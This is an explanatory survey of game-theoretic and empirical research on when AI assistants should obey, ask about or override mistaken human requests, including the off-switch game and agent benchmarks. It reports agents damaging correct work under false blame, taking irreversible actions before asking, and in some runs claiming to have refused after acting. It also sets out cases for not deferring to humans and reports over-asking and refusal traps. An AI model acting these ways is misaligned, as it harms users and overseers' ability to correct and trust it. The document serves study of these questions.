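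The extra 8 is the value of the information in her answer. In the other 40% of cases, the booking would have lost her 20 on average, so her refusal prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, prove a general version. A robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, in which case a human can switch it off. The robot wants to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what the human wants. If U is the utility of the planned action, and the human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, the gain from waiting is:

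gain = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

The first term is the gain over switching off and the second is the gain over acting at once. For Rob they are 18 and 8, so waiting beats the best alternative by 8. Neither term can be negative, so the robot never has a reason to avoid the human's decision, even if it is very confident in its plan. The proof assumes that asking does not reduce the payoff. If asking Alice would reduce it by more than 8, Rob should book at once.

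### If Alice is misinformed

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that the human and the robot may have different information, but their concern is a robot that lacks a fact the human knows. In Fred's case the human lacks the fact. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the human to make errors at different rates for good and bad actions. If Alice refuses a share r of the good bookings and accepts a share a of the bad ones, letting her decide is worth:

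18 × (1 − r) − 8 × a

Wrong acceptances can't make asking worse than booking at once. Even if she accepts every bad booking, the result is 10, because Rob would have made those bookings anyway. But if she refuses more than 44% of the good bookings, Rob does better by not asking. If she wrongly accepts and wrongly refuses at the same rate, the limit is about 31%.

A false belief can cause either kind of error. Suppose Alice wrongly thinks that the hotel is an hour from her meeting, which makes it seem d points worse than it is. She then refuses the hotel whenever its true utility is below d, and letting her decide is worth 18 − d²/200.

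| How much worse the hotel seems (d) | Value of letting Alice decide |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 |
| 10 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 40 | 10 |
| 50 | 5.5 |
| 60 | 0 |

A small misconception does little harm because it changes her decision only when the hotel is worth little to her. If d is more than 40 and Rob can't tell her where the hotel is, Rob should book without asking. If Rob can tell her and she believes it, letting her decide is worth 18 again. The off-switch game doesn't include the option of telling her.

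Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human mistakes as random noise that is rarer when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, Alice would misjudge a hotel worth 10 about 27% of the time and a hotel worth 40 only 2% of the time. She would be wrong in 14% of all cases, and letting her decide would be worth 16.5, compared with 14.4 if the same number of errors were spread evenly over all hotels. False beliefs may lower the value further, since the errors they cause need not be concentrated in cases where little is at stake.

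### What the guarantee assumes

Neth argues that the guarantee needs three strong assumptions. One is that the robot maximises expected utility. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and a robot following one of them might prefer not to hear from Alice in case her answer was misleading. Another is that the robot is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes's rule. Exact updating is often too hard to compute, and Neth points out that any chance of failing to do it makes it rational in some situations to refuse free information.

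The third assumption, that Alice's decision shows what she really prefers, matters most for mistaken requests. In Neth's example, Rob is more confident and thinks the hotel's utility is between −10 and 90. Booking at once is then worth 40, and letting a perfectly reliable Alice decide is worth 40.5. If a share ε of her answers is misleading, both when the hotel is good and when it is bad, letting her decide is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Booking at once is therefore better when ε is above about 1.2%, compared with 31% in Russell's example. The limit is lower because Rob is so confident that Alice's veto can save only half a point on average, while a wrong veto loses 45.

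Neth's example satisfies all the conditions of Good's theorem that free information can't hurt. Deferring to Alice can still hurt because Rob has to obey her answer, whereas if it only listened, it could ignore her. If 2% of her answers are misleading and she refuses, there is still a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. Booking it is then worth 2.8 on average, because good bookings gain much more than bad ones lose. Rob would therefore book whatever she said, so her answer would make no difference. If Rob had promised to obey, the expected result would be about 0.3 lower.

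One could object that Rob is right not to defer in such a case, and Neth agrees if Rob's starting estimate is reasonable. But the purpose of making robots defer was to protect people when designers specify people's preferences wrongly, and a correct starting estimate is presumably just as hard to specify. Suppose Rob believes the range is −10 to 90 when it is really −40 to 60. If 2% of answers are misleading, Rob books at once, which is worth 10, while letting Alice decide would be worth 17.5. Deferring loses 0.3 if Rob's estimate is right and gains 7.5 if it is wrong in this way. A designer who sees more than about a 4% chance of that error should therefore make Rob defer, even though Rob's own calculation favours booking.

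### Learning what someone wants from their orders

A robot that receives many orders from the same person can learn to recognise bad ones. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this as a series of rounds. In each round, the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The person knows how much they value each feature of an action, such as speed or safety, but the robot has to infer these weights from the orders.

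Milli and colleagues measure a robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is how much better its choice is, on average, than the action the person ordered. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any robot that does better must sometimes disobey. The optimal robot considers all the weights the person might have, given their orders so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. On average this is never worse than obeying, because the robot can still choose the ordered action whenever that looks best.

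Their main theorem is that the optimal robot always obeys if and only if the person is rational, meaning that they always order the action that is best for them. Any weights that fit a rational person's orders make the latest order the best action, so the robot has no reason to depart from it. If the person sometimes errs, the robot eventually learns the weights well enough to recognise a bad order. "Always" means in every round, so a robot may still obey an imperfect person for a long time, just as Fred's assistant hands over box A at p = 0.70 when it can't ask.

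In the simulations, each round offered 10 actions with 10 features, and the person made random errors that were rarer when more was at stake. The robot chose actions using the feature weights that best explained the person's orders. It earned more than a robot that always obeyed, and its obedience fell over time until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. The robot's eventual advantage was larger when the person made more errors, but it took longer to appear because error-prone orders are weaker evidence of what someone wants.

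### When the robot's model is wrong

These results depend on the robot knowing which features matter. When Milli and colleagues removed some features from the robot's model, the robot obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. A robot that can't represent something the person cares about, such as the carving on box A, can mistake a sensible order for an error.

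Extra features did much less harm than missing ones. A robot with irrelevant features in its model obeyed more than the ideal robot, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a way for the robot to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders, whatever they are, and for each one works out what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. If it has the right features, it should nearly always have chosen the ordered action, since some set of weights can explain almost any single order. If it often would have chosen something else, its model is probably missing features, and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, this check helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

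The people in this model make random errors but have no false beliefs. Milli and colleagues say future work should consider other kinds of human error, and cite work by Evans and colleagues that includes false beliefs. The difference matters because random errors tend to cancel out over many orders, whereas a false belief can produce the same error every time.

Suppose the assistant is certain that the diamond is in box B and starts out 95% sure that Fred wants it. It assumes that people name the wrong box at random 20% of the time. When Fred asks for box A, the assistant calculates an 83% probability that he made an error. This drops to 54% after a second request and 23% after a third, so the assistant now believes he probably wants box A itself. But if Fred asked each time because he thinks the diamond is in box A, the second and third requests contained no new information.

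A robot whose model leaves out the person's false beliefs can therefore be too obedient, because it explains each mistaken order as an unusual preference. The ten-order check wouldn't reveal this problem, since the invented preference fits the orders well. Leaving out something the person values has the opposite effect on obedience.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The assistant knows where the diamond is, and Fred knows what he wants it for. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases like this, in which the human is rational but each side has private information. In its first example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely,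 and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user has to decide without knowing which code it has. The user's best rule is then to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 1.75, because legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth 3. So an assistant that serves a perfectly rational person can still have a reason not to defer.

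Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can safely make every decision. In the original off-switch game, the human was that side. Communication can also put either side in that position. If Fred can tell the assistant everything relevant about what he wants, the assistant can choose the box, and if the assistant can tell Fred everything it knows about the boxes, Fred can choose.

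Between these extremes, giving the user more information can, surprisingly, make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the user at first knows only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant does best by always waiting. When the user learns the full number, the best policy is for the assistant to wait for one kind of code and run the other without asking, which improves the average result from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues also give an example in which an assistant defers less after losing some of its own information.

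Being able to communicate a little can also make an assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues prove this with an abstract example, retold here as a story. In their version, an assistant that always waits does equally well, so one payoff below is slightly higher to break the tie. The assistant can see whether a parcel contains a ring, a watch or a scarf, and only Fred knows who it is for. All twelve combinations of item and recipient are equally likely, and not posting the parcel is worth 0.

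| Recipient | Ring | Watch | Scarf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Bob | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| Cat | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| Dora | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Suppose Fred can only approve or refuse. If the assistant can't tell him anything about the contents, it should always wait for his decision. He approves only parcels for Dora, who likes everything, and the average result is 5. If the assistant can show him a red or a green light, it should use red for the ring and green for the watch, wait for his decision on both, and post scarves without asking, since a scarf never does much harm. This raises the average to 6.58. If it always waited, one light would have to stand for two kinds of parcel, and the best possible average would be 6.5. With a third light, it could identify the contents of every parcel, and always waiting would again be best, with an average of 6.92.

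The assistant takes the scarf decisions away from Fred for a very small gain. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs may not include everything people care about, so the policy with the highest payoff isn't always desirable. If Fred would give up more than 0.25 per scarf to keep his say, the assistant with two lights should always wait.

### A question that works as a warning

Human supervisors may not realise how much they can learn from an assistant's question. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the human operator can't see from the floor. For this operator, the retrieval is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard,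 so she expects the retrieval to be worth 49 and would let it go ahead.

The robot can act or ask, and asking reduces the payoff by 100. If the operator doesn't treat the question as evidence, she will approve the retrieval, so the robot gains nothing by asking. It therefore acts without asking, and the stack will probably fall. But if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she will infer from the question that the shelf is unsafe and stop the retrieval. The robot isn't sure that she would mind the damage this much, but under this shared rule, asking is still worthwhile if the chance that she would is above 100/840, or about 12%.

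The more often the robot asks, the weaker a warning each question is. Suppose it always asks when there is a hazard and sometimes asks when there isn't. The operator should stop the retrieval if, after hearing the question, she puts the chance of a hazard above 34%. If hazards affect 5% of retrievals, a question raises the chance above 34% only if the robot asks before fewer than about 10% of the safe ones. If it asks more often than that, she should approve every retrieval, and the questions no longer prevent any accidents.

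Tong also considers repeated rounds, in which the operator can learn from what happens. In the warehouse, the operator would usually learn by seeing a stack fall or an item drop. The robot could prevent the accident by saying that the bracket is broken, but the game doesn't allow such a message. Fred's assistant can include the missing fact in its question, and then Fred doesn't have to work out why it asked.

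### The guide dog's choice

Guide dogs learn to refuse commands that would put their handlers in danger, a skill known as intelligent disobedience. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a handler who proposes an action and a dog that either obeys or disobeys. Some actions reach the goal, some are harmful and some are neither. The handler can recognise an action that reaches the goal but can't tell which of the others are harmful. The dog can tell all three kinds apart. If it disobeys, the pair stay where they are and the handler can propose something else.

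| Proposed action | Handler's payoff if the dog obeys | Dog's payoff if it obeys | Dog's payoff if it disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Harmful | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If the game lasts one step, the dog should refuse harmful actions and obey all others. (According to one sentence in the paper, the dog should also refuse harmless actions that don't reach the goal, but the formula beside it and the payoffs both imply that it should obey.) If the handler can reach the goal, she proposes that action and the dog obeys. If she can't, she gets 0 whatever she proposes, because the dog refuses anything harmful.

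In a longer game the dog can keep the handler safe without getting her to the goal. Hornig and Mirsky define a "safety trap" as a set of places from which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another place in the set. The handler keeps proposing actions and the dog keeps refusing the harmful ones, earning a point each time. The dog therefore prefers the trap to the goal, where the game would end. Hornig and Mirsky argue that the handler can prevent this by insisting on actions that reach the goal, since the dog then loses a point for each refusal. They conclude that if the goal is reachable from the starting point, optimal play will reach it.

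The payoffs don't seem to guarantee this. Suppose the handler is one move from a place where she could reach the goal. She has four commands that look alike to her. Three are harmful, and the fourth is the move she needs. If she picks at random, a dog that refuses all four gains three points for every one it loses, or half a point per command on average. It can keep doing this forever, so it has no reason to let her make the right move.

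The problem comes from rewarding the dog for each harmful command it refuses. If a correct refusal were worth 0 instead of 1, the dog would gain nothing by holding the handler back. Fred's table already gives both correct responses a loss of 0, so the assistant has no reason to prefer that Fred make mistakes.

A safety trap can also end in harm if the dog makes mistakes, as Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge. If the dog has a 1% chance of missing each harmful command, the handler has a 63% chance of coming to harm over a hundred of them.

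The dog in this game cannot ask a question or explain a refusal. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes a broader five-step process. The assistant keeps track of standing goals such as safety, interprets the immediate command, infers the plan behind it and checks whether that plan conflicts with any of the goals. If it does, the assistant can suggest another plan, ask for clarification or override the command.

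In Mirsky's example, a handler tells a guide robot to take the next turn. The turn is safe, but the robot can see that the route leads to a crossing the handler can't use safely, so it immediately suggests a different route. The dog in the game would have to obey, because the turn itself is harmless, and could refuse only at the crossing.

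## When the assistant's confidence is wrong

An assistant that overrides an order relies on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Suppose Fred's assistant estimates p at 0.95 for a type of request that is mistaken only 70% of the time. This estimate is above the upper threshold of 0.93, so the assistant hands over box B without asking and calculates an expected loss of 1.5. The true expected loss is 9, because 30% of the people making these requests want box A. If people always answer correctly, asking has a loss of 2, so the overconfidence adds 7 to the expected loss. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking has an expected loss of 3.6 and the overconfidence adds 5.4.

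An assistant's probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so when a calibrated assistant gives requests a p of 0.70, about 70% of them are mistaken. A miscalibrated estimate does harm only if it puts p on the wrong side of a threshold. In every row of the table, 70% of the requests are mistaken and people answer truthfully.

| Reported p | Response | Loss the assistant expects | True expected loss | Extra loss |
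|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Comply | 1.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.50 | Ask | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.90 | Ask | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.95 | Override | 1.5 | 9 | 7 |

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) study a machine that either acts on its own prediction or passes the decision to a person. Its best threshold has the same form as Fred's upper threshold, 1 − c / L_O. They prove that if the machine's estimates are all too high or too low by the same amount, the expected loss rises with the size of that bias. If Fred's assistant always overestimates p by 0.10, it starts overriding at a true p of 0.83 instead of 0.93. It also complies only when the true p is below 0.10, so it asks more people who knew what they were doing.

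An assistant's estimate of its own accuracy can be close on average but far off for particular kinds of request. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight language models predict decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then choose whether to act on the prediction or escalate it to a person. They inferred each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. GPT-5-mini's estimate was 80% on average, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But the estimate was 38 percentage points too low on some groups of loan applications and 27 points too high on some groups of online comments. An assistant with these errors would ask too often where its estimate was too low and override too often where it was too high. Across all the models and groups of cases, about two thirds of the estimates were too high.

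Calibration alone isn't enough, either. If 70% of all requests are mistaken, an assistant that gives every request a 0.70 probability of being mistaken is calibrated, but it has to ask about all of them.

### Getting a probability from a language model

One way for a designer to get a probability from a language model is to ask it the same question repeatedly. If the model judges Fred's request to be mistaken in eight answers out of ten, the designer can put p at about 0.8. That figure measures how consistent the model's answers are. If its record of the diamond's location is wrong, all ten answers will rest on the same error.

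Another way is to ask the model how confident it is. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions of different difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 94% on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, and 89% on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 6 points on GPQA Diamond and 51 on Humanity's Last Exam. A designer who had checked the model's calibration only on GPQA Diamond would have trusted its stated confidence far too much on the harder test.

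A model's stated confidence may also measure its readiness to commit to an answer rather than its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) adapts an experiment on rodents. A model answers a question, its confidence is recorded, and it then either gives the answer to an imaginary user or says that it doesn't know. Confidence was more closely related to this choice than to whether the answer was right. A stated 0.95 from Fred's assistant may therefore partly reflect its readiness to hand over box B.

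Language models also assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. If the prompt labels the options A, B and so on, a designer can read off the probability of each letter, though these numbers aren't available for many commercial models. A designer can also combine several of these signals, using labelled cases to learn how much weight to give each one. For Fred's assistant, labelling the cases would first require finding out what a few hundred people would have asked for if they had known the facts.

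### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents KnowNo, a system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. A language model proposes several actions, and a method called conformal prediction keeps only the plausible ones. The robot carries out the action if only one is left and asks for help if there are more.

To apply the method to Fred, the designer collects past requests and the right box for each. Suppose that in 90% of them, the assistant had given the right box a probability of at least 0.25. For each new request, the assistant then keeps every box that meets this threshold. At p = 0.70, box A has a probability of 0.30, so the assistant keeps both boxes and asks. At p = 0.86, box A has a probability of only 0.14, so the assistant keeps only box B and hands it over. If new requests resemble the old ones, the boxes it keeps will include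 the right one about 90% of the time. The method's main advantage is that this holds even if the assistant's probabilities are badly calibrated.

However, the guarantee covers all requests together, including those the assistant asks about. A set with both boxes always contains the right one, so every miss happens when the assistant acts without asking. If it acts on 20 requests in 100 and asks about the other 80, as many as 10 of the 20 actions could be wrong.

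The 90% target also doesn't depend on the losses, so it treats a wrong override the same as a wrong compliance. Derner points out that the guarantee also does not carry over to a different domain. For mistaken requests, the collected cases would also have to record which box each person would have wanted if they had known the facts. If the cases recorded only which box people asked for, the guarantee would be that the set usually contains box A.

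### CATWAY's four conditions

CATWAY, Derner's system for robots, decides whether to carry out, question or refuse an instruction. It estimates calibrated probabilities that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then chooses the response with the lowest expected loss.

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
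| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold for executing depends on what else the instruction might be. If the only alternative is that it is ambiguous, the robot should execute when the probability of "clear" is above 5/6. If the alternative is that it is infeasible, the threshold is 2/3, and if the alternative is that it is unsafe, the threshold is 18/19. In general, the robot should execute when

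P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

If there is a 90% chance that the instruction is clear, the robot should therefore execute it if the other 10% is the chance that it is ambiguous, but ask if the other 10% is the chance that it is unsafe. A single confidence figure wouldn't distinguish these cases.

The infeasible condition comes closest to a mistaken request. In the household tests, each infeasible instruction names a missing variant of something in view, as if someone asked for strawberry yogurt when there is only vanilla. The person probably believes the robot can see some strawberry yogurt, and might ask for vanilla if they knew it couldn't. But CATWAY can't override a request, so the right response in these tests is to refuse. If the robot asks what the person wants, a scripted reply confirms the instruction and leaves the false belief uncorrected. Some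 unsafe instructions may also be mistaken, if the speaker doesn't know about a weight limit, for example. Fred's request would count as clear, because box A exists and the robot is allowed to fetch it, so CATWAY would bring him the empty box even with perfectly calibrated probabilities.

### How CATWAY performed

Derner tested CATWAY with three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step. The model classifies an instruction ten times, then rates its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk in a single answer. A logistic regression turns the classifications and ratings into four probabilities. Derner fitted it on 432 household instructions and kept it unchanged for all the tests. The tests used 441 other household instructions, 181 for a factory arm and an indoor delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other researchers.

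| Mean loss per instruction | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Conformal rule based on KnowNo | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Direct prompt | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Agent that writes a plan, with no gate | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

CATWAY had a significantly lower loss than the last three methods in the table in all 18 household comparisons, 9 of 18 with the new robots and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. Its loss was never significantly higher. It asked questions about 29% of household instructions, compared with 23% for the direct prompt, and executed only 72% of the clear ones, compared with the direct prompt's 92%.

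CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any model. This doesn't show that it is safer than the alternatives, because the direct prompt executed only one unsafe instruction in 852 decisions.

The comparison also favours CATWAY in two ways. First, the three methods it beat had no labelled examples to learn from, and outside the household tests CATWAY did no better than the conformal rule, which had the same examples as CATWAY. Second, Derner defined 120 variants after seeing test results, then chose CATWAY from them mechanically using only the household training data.

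### When ten answers agree

The ten votes are much less informative without the ratings. On the household training data, all ten agreed for 74% to 98% of instructions, depending on the model. With four conditions, the estimated probability of each is

(number of votes + ν) / (10 + 4ν)

The parameter ν, which Derner fits to the labelled data, leaves some probability for conditions that received no votes. After ten votes for "clear", executing has an expected loss of 28ν / (10 + 4ν), and asking has an expected loss of 1. The robot therefore executes only if ν is below 5/12, or about 0.417.

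For Gemma without reasoning, the fitted value was 0.447. A robot relying on the votes alone therefore asked about every instruction for which all ten votes were "clear", and it executed no clear instructions in any test. Claude Haiku without reasoning had the same problem. On the household test, this caution did little harm, because 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. With the new robots, all 42 unanimous "clear" votes were right, and the mean loss was 0.27. With a value of 0.398, the next lower one that Derner tried, the loss would have been 0.04.

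When a model's votes are nearly always unanimous, calibration amounts to deciding whether to trust unanimous votes, and the right decision can differ between a kitchen and a factory. The ratings help because they can vary even when the votes are unanimous. For each model, CATWAY with ratings executed at least 89% of the instructions for the new robots that the model's votes had unanimously called clear.

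### Telling a model what errors cost

A designer could also tell the model what each error costs and leave the decision to it. Derner cites three studies of this approach.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models multiple-choice questions and told them the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In one condition, a wrong answer lost a point while a right answer and a refusal both scored 0, so refusing was always best. On difficult science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers replaced the questions with a pure gamble with the same scoring, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could do the arithmetic but often didn't apply it while answering a question.

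Using separate calls to answer, estimate confidence and decide helped when errors carried a large penalty. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, the average score on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31. Setting out the same three steps in a single prompt made almost no difference. The models behind these results are old, but two early reasoning models also did better with separate calls.

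Wang and colleagues varied the penalty λ for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. A model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ). At λ = 14 this is 0.93, the same as Fred's upper threshold, and at λ = 100 it is 0.99. The models answered nearly every question whatever the penalty, and telling them to use their confidence to decide had little effect.

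The researchers then applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved, but none reached 0, the score for never answering. The right decision rule removed much of the loss, and the rest came from overstated confidence.

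DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave their models a hint and stated its accuracy, so the models didn't have to estimate it. With no costs mentioned, GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the hint was 53% accurate. A fitted line put this threshold above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, which implies that it would usually escalate even when it was certain to be right. Thresholds also differed widely within model families, so a designer can't infer one model's threshold from another's.

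Two of the models were then told that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| | No costs stated | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62% | 64% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65% | 76% | 73% | 87% |

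Qwen improved only when it was given both the costs and time to reason. Similarly, in the tests of REVOIR, extra reasoning alone hardly changed how often GPT-5.4-mini asked for clarification.

Training on worked examples of the calculation raised Qwen's share of right choices to nearly 100%, including on film recommendations, which the training had left out. Without the hint, the figure fell to about 84% because the model, which had learned how to use a probability but not how to find one, made up an accuracy for the calculation. Fred's assistant would have the same problem, since nobody tells it how often people in his position are mistaken.

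In Derner's more recent tests, the prompt that stated the losses did better than the direct prompt on all three test sets. Outside the household tests, it was not significantly worse than CATWAY for four of the six model set-ups. Some newer models therefore seem to take moderate losses into account. But the other two set-ups, both without reasoning, did significantly worse than CATWAY on every test set, so a designer would need to test a model before relying on it to do the calculation.

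### Whether agents hold back

A wrong action by an agent that uses software tools can do more damage than a wrong answer to a quiz question. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one version of each task, the agent should do as asked. The other version has a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting evidence, that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it responds correctly to both versions, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0.

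The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models responded correctly to 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those they should not have done. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better on the tasks it should not have done than on those it should have. All these models have newer successors, but models that did better on ordinary tasks didn't reliably show more restraint. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models did better than older ones on tasks they should have done, but worse on tasks they should not have done.

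Agents did worst on conflicting evidence, passing 28% of pairs on average. This category is one of the closest to Fred's case. In one task, the user asks for a briefing based on a file that "should be the approved 2024 draft". The file's details give the year as 2024, but a registry of reports lists the approved version as 2025. An agent that writes the briefing anyway is acting on a premise that may be false. Agents did best when a tool was missing, passing 67% of pairs on average. An agent can discover that a tool is missing without doubting anything the user said.

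The agents also behaved much the same whatever the stakes. They correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. In terms of Fred's thresholds, they behaved as if L_C were the same for both kinds of task.

Some of the evidence that should have stopped the agents appeared only after they had started work. In 74% of these failures, the agent had received the evidence from a tool and carried on. It may not have understood the evidence, so we can't tell how many of these failures came from a poor estimate of p and how many from a poor decision.

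The order of an agent's steps can matter as much as its confidence. When a user asked to cancel a flight and rebook with contradictory requirements, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. By then, asking the user could no longer save the original booking. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took the action and then claimed to have refused.

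The benchmark scores a refusal and a question equally, so it can't measure whether agents ask useful questions. An agent could pass the briefing task by asking the user to confirm the year, but the user might just repeat the same false belief.

### Agents falsely accused of mistakes

An agent can be right about the facts and still give way to someone who is wrong. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) test this in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* with *CAVE-Bench*, a benchmark of 365 tasks. They put an agent in charge of correct work, then falsely blame that work for a later problem. The agent can find evidence that supports the work, but it cannot get the fact that would settle the matter. It should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

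This is a mistaken request, since the person wants a working system and wrongly believes that the agent's work broke it. Across fourteen models working in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the model damaged the correct work ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7). In one task, a manager blamed a website's approved security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6-Sol found that the certificate had no replacement and that removing it would cut off secure access to the site. It removed the certificate anyway, while three other models kept it and asked the provider to check.

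A complaint is evidence of a mistake, so it should make the agent somewhat less sure of its work. Suppose 5% of its finished work is wrong, and people complain about 80% of the wrong work and 20% of the correct work. After a complaint, the chance that the work is wrong rises from 5% to about 17%. That may justify asking a question, but an agent that immediately undid the work would destroy correct work about five times out of six.

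Weaker models usually accepted the blame and then damaged the work. Stronger models more often failed to act on the evidence they had. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of these it had first cited the evidence supporting the work. A more accurate p would not have been enough to prevent the damage in those runs, because the agent already had the relevant evidence and did not act on it.

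Who made the accusation and where it appeared also mattered. Of all the kinds of pressure, accusations from someone in authority led to the highest average harm. Some deference to a manager is reasonable if managers are usually better informed. But every accusation in the benchmark is false, so an agent that never changed its finished work would have a harm score of 0, even if it would also ignore justified complaints. *BASIS* has a similar weakness, since all its users are mistaken.

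Mao and colleagues tried three remedies with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, using four different agent programs.

| Remedy | Runs with damage | Average harm (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 34.4 |
| Instruction to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work | 13.2% | 11.4 |
| Block on every destructive action until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms again | 11.9% | 9.6 |
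| The same block, applied only when the agent seems to be giving way or ignoring evidence | 10.8% | 8.9 |

The instruction was best at stopping agents from accepting false blame, and the last block was best at preventing damage after they had accepted it. Neither result shows how often these remedies would obstruct a needed correction. The blocks also let a destructive action through if the user confirms it a second time, which someone who sincerely but mistakenly believes the accusation will probably do.
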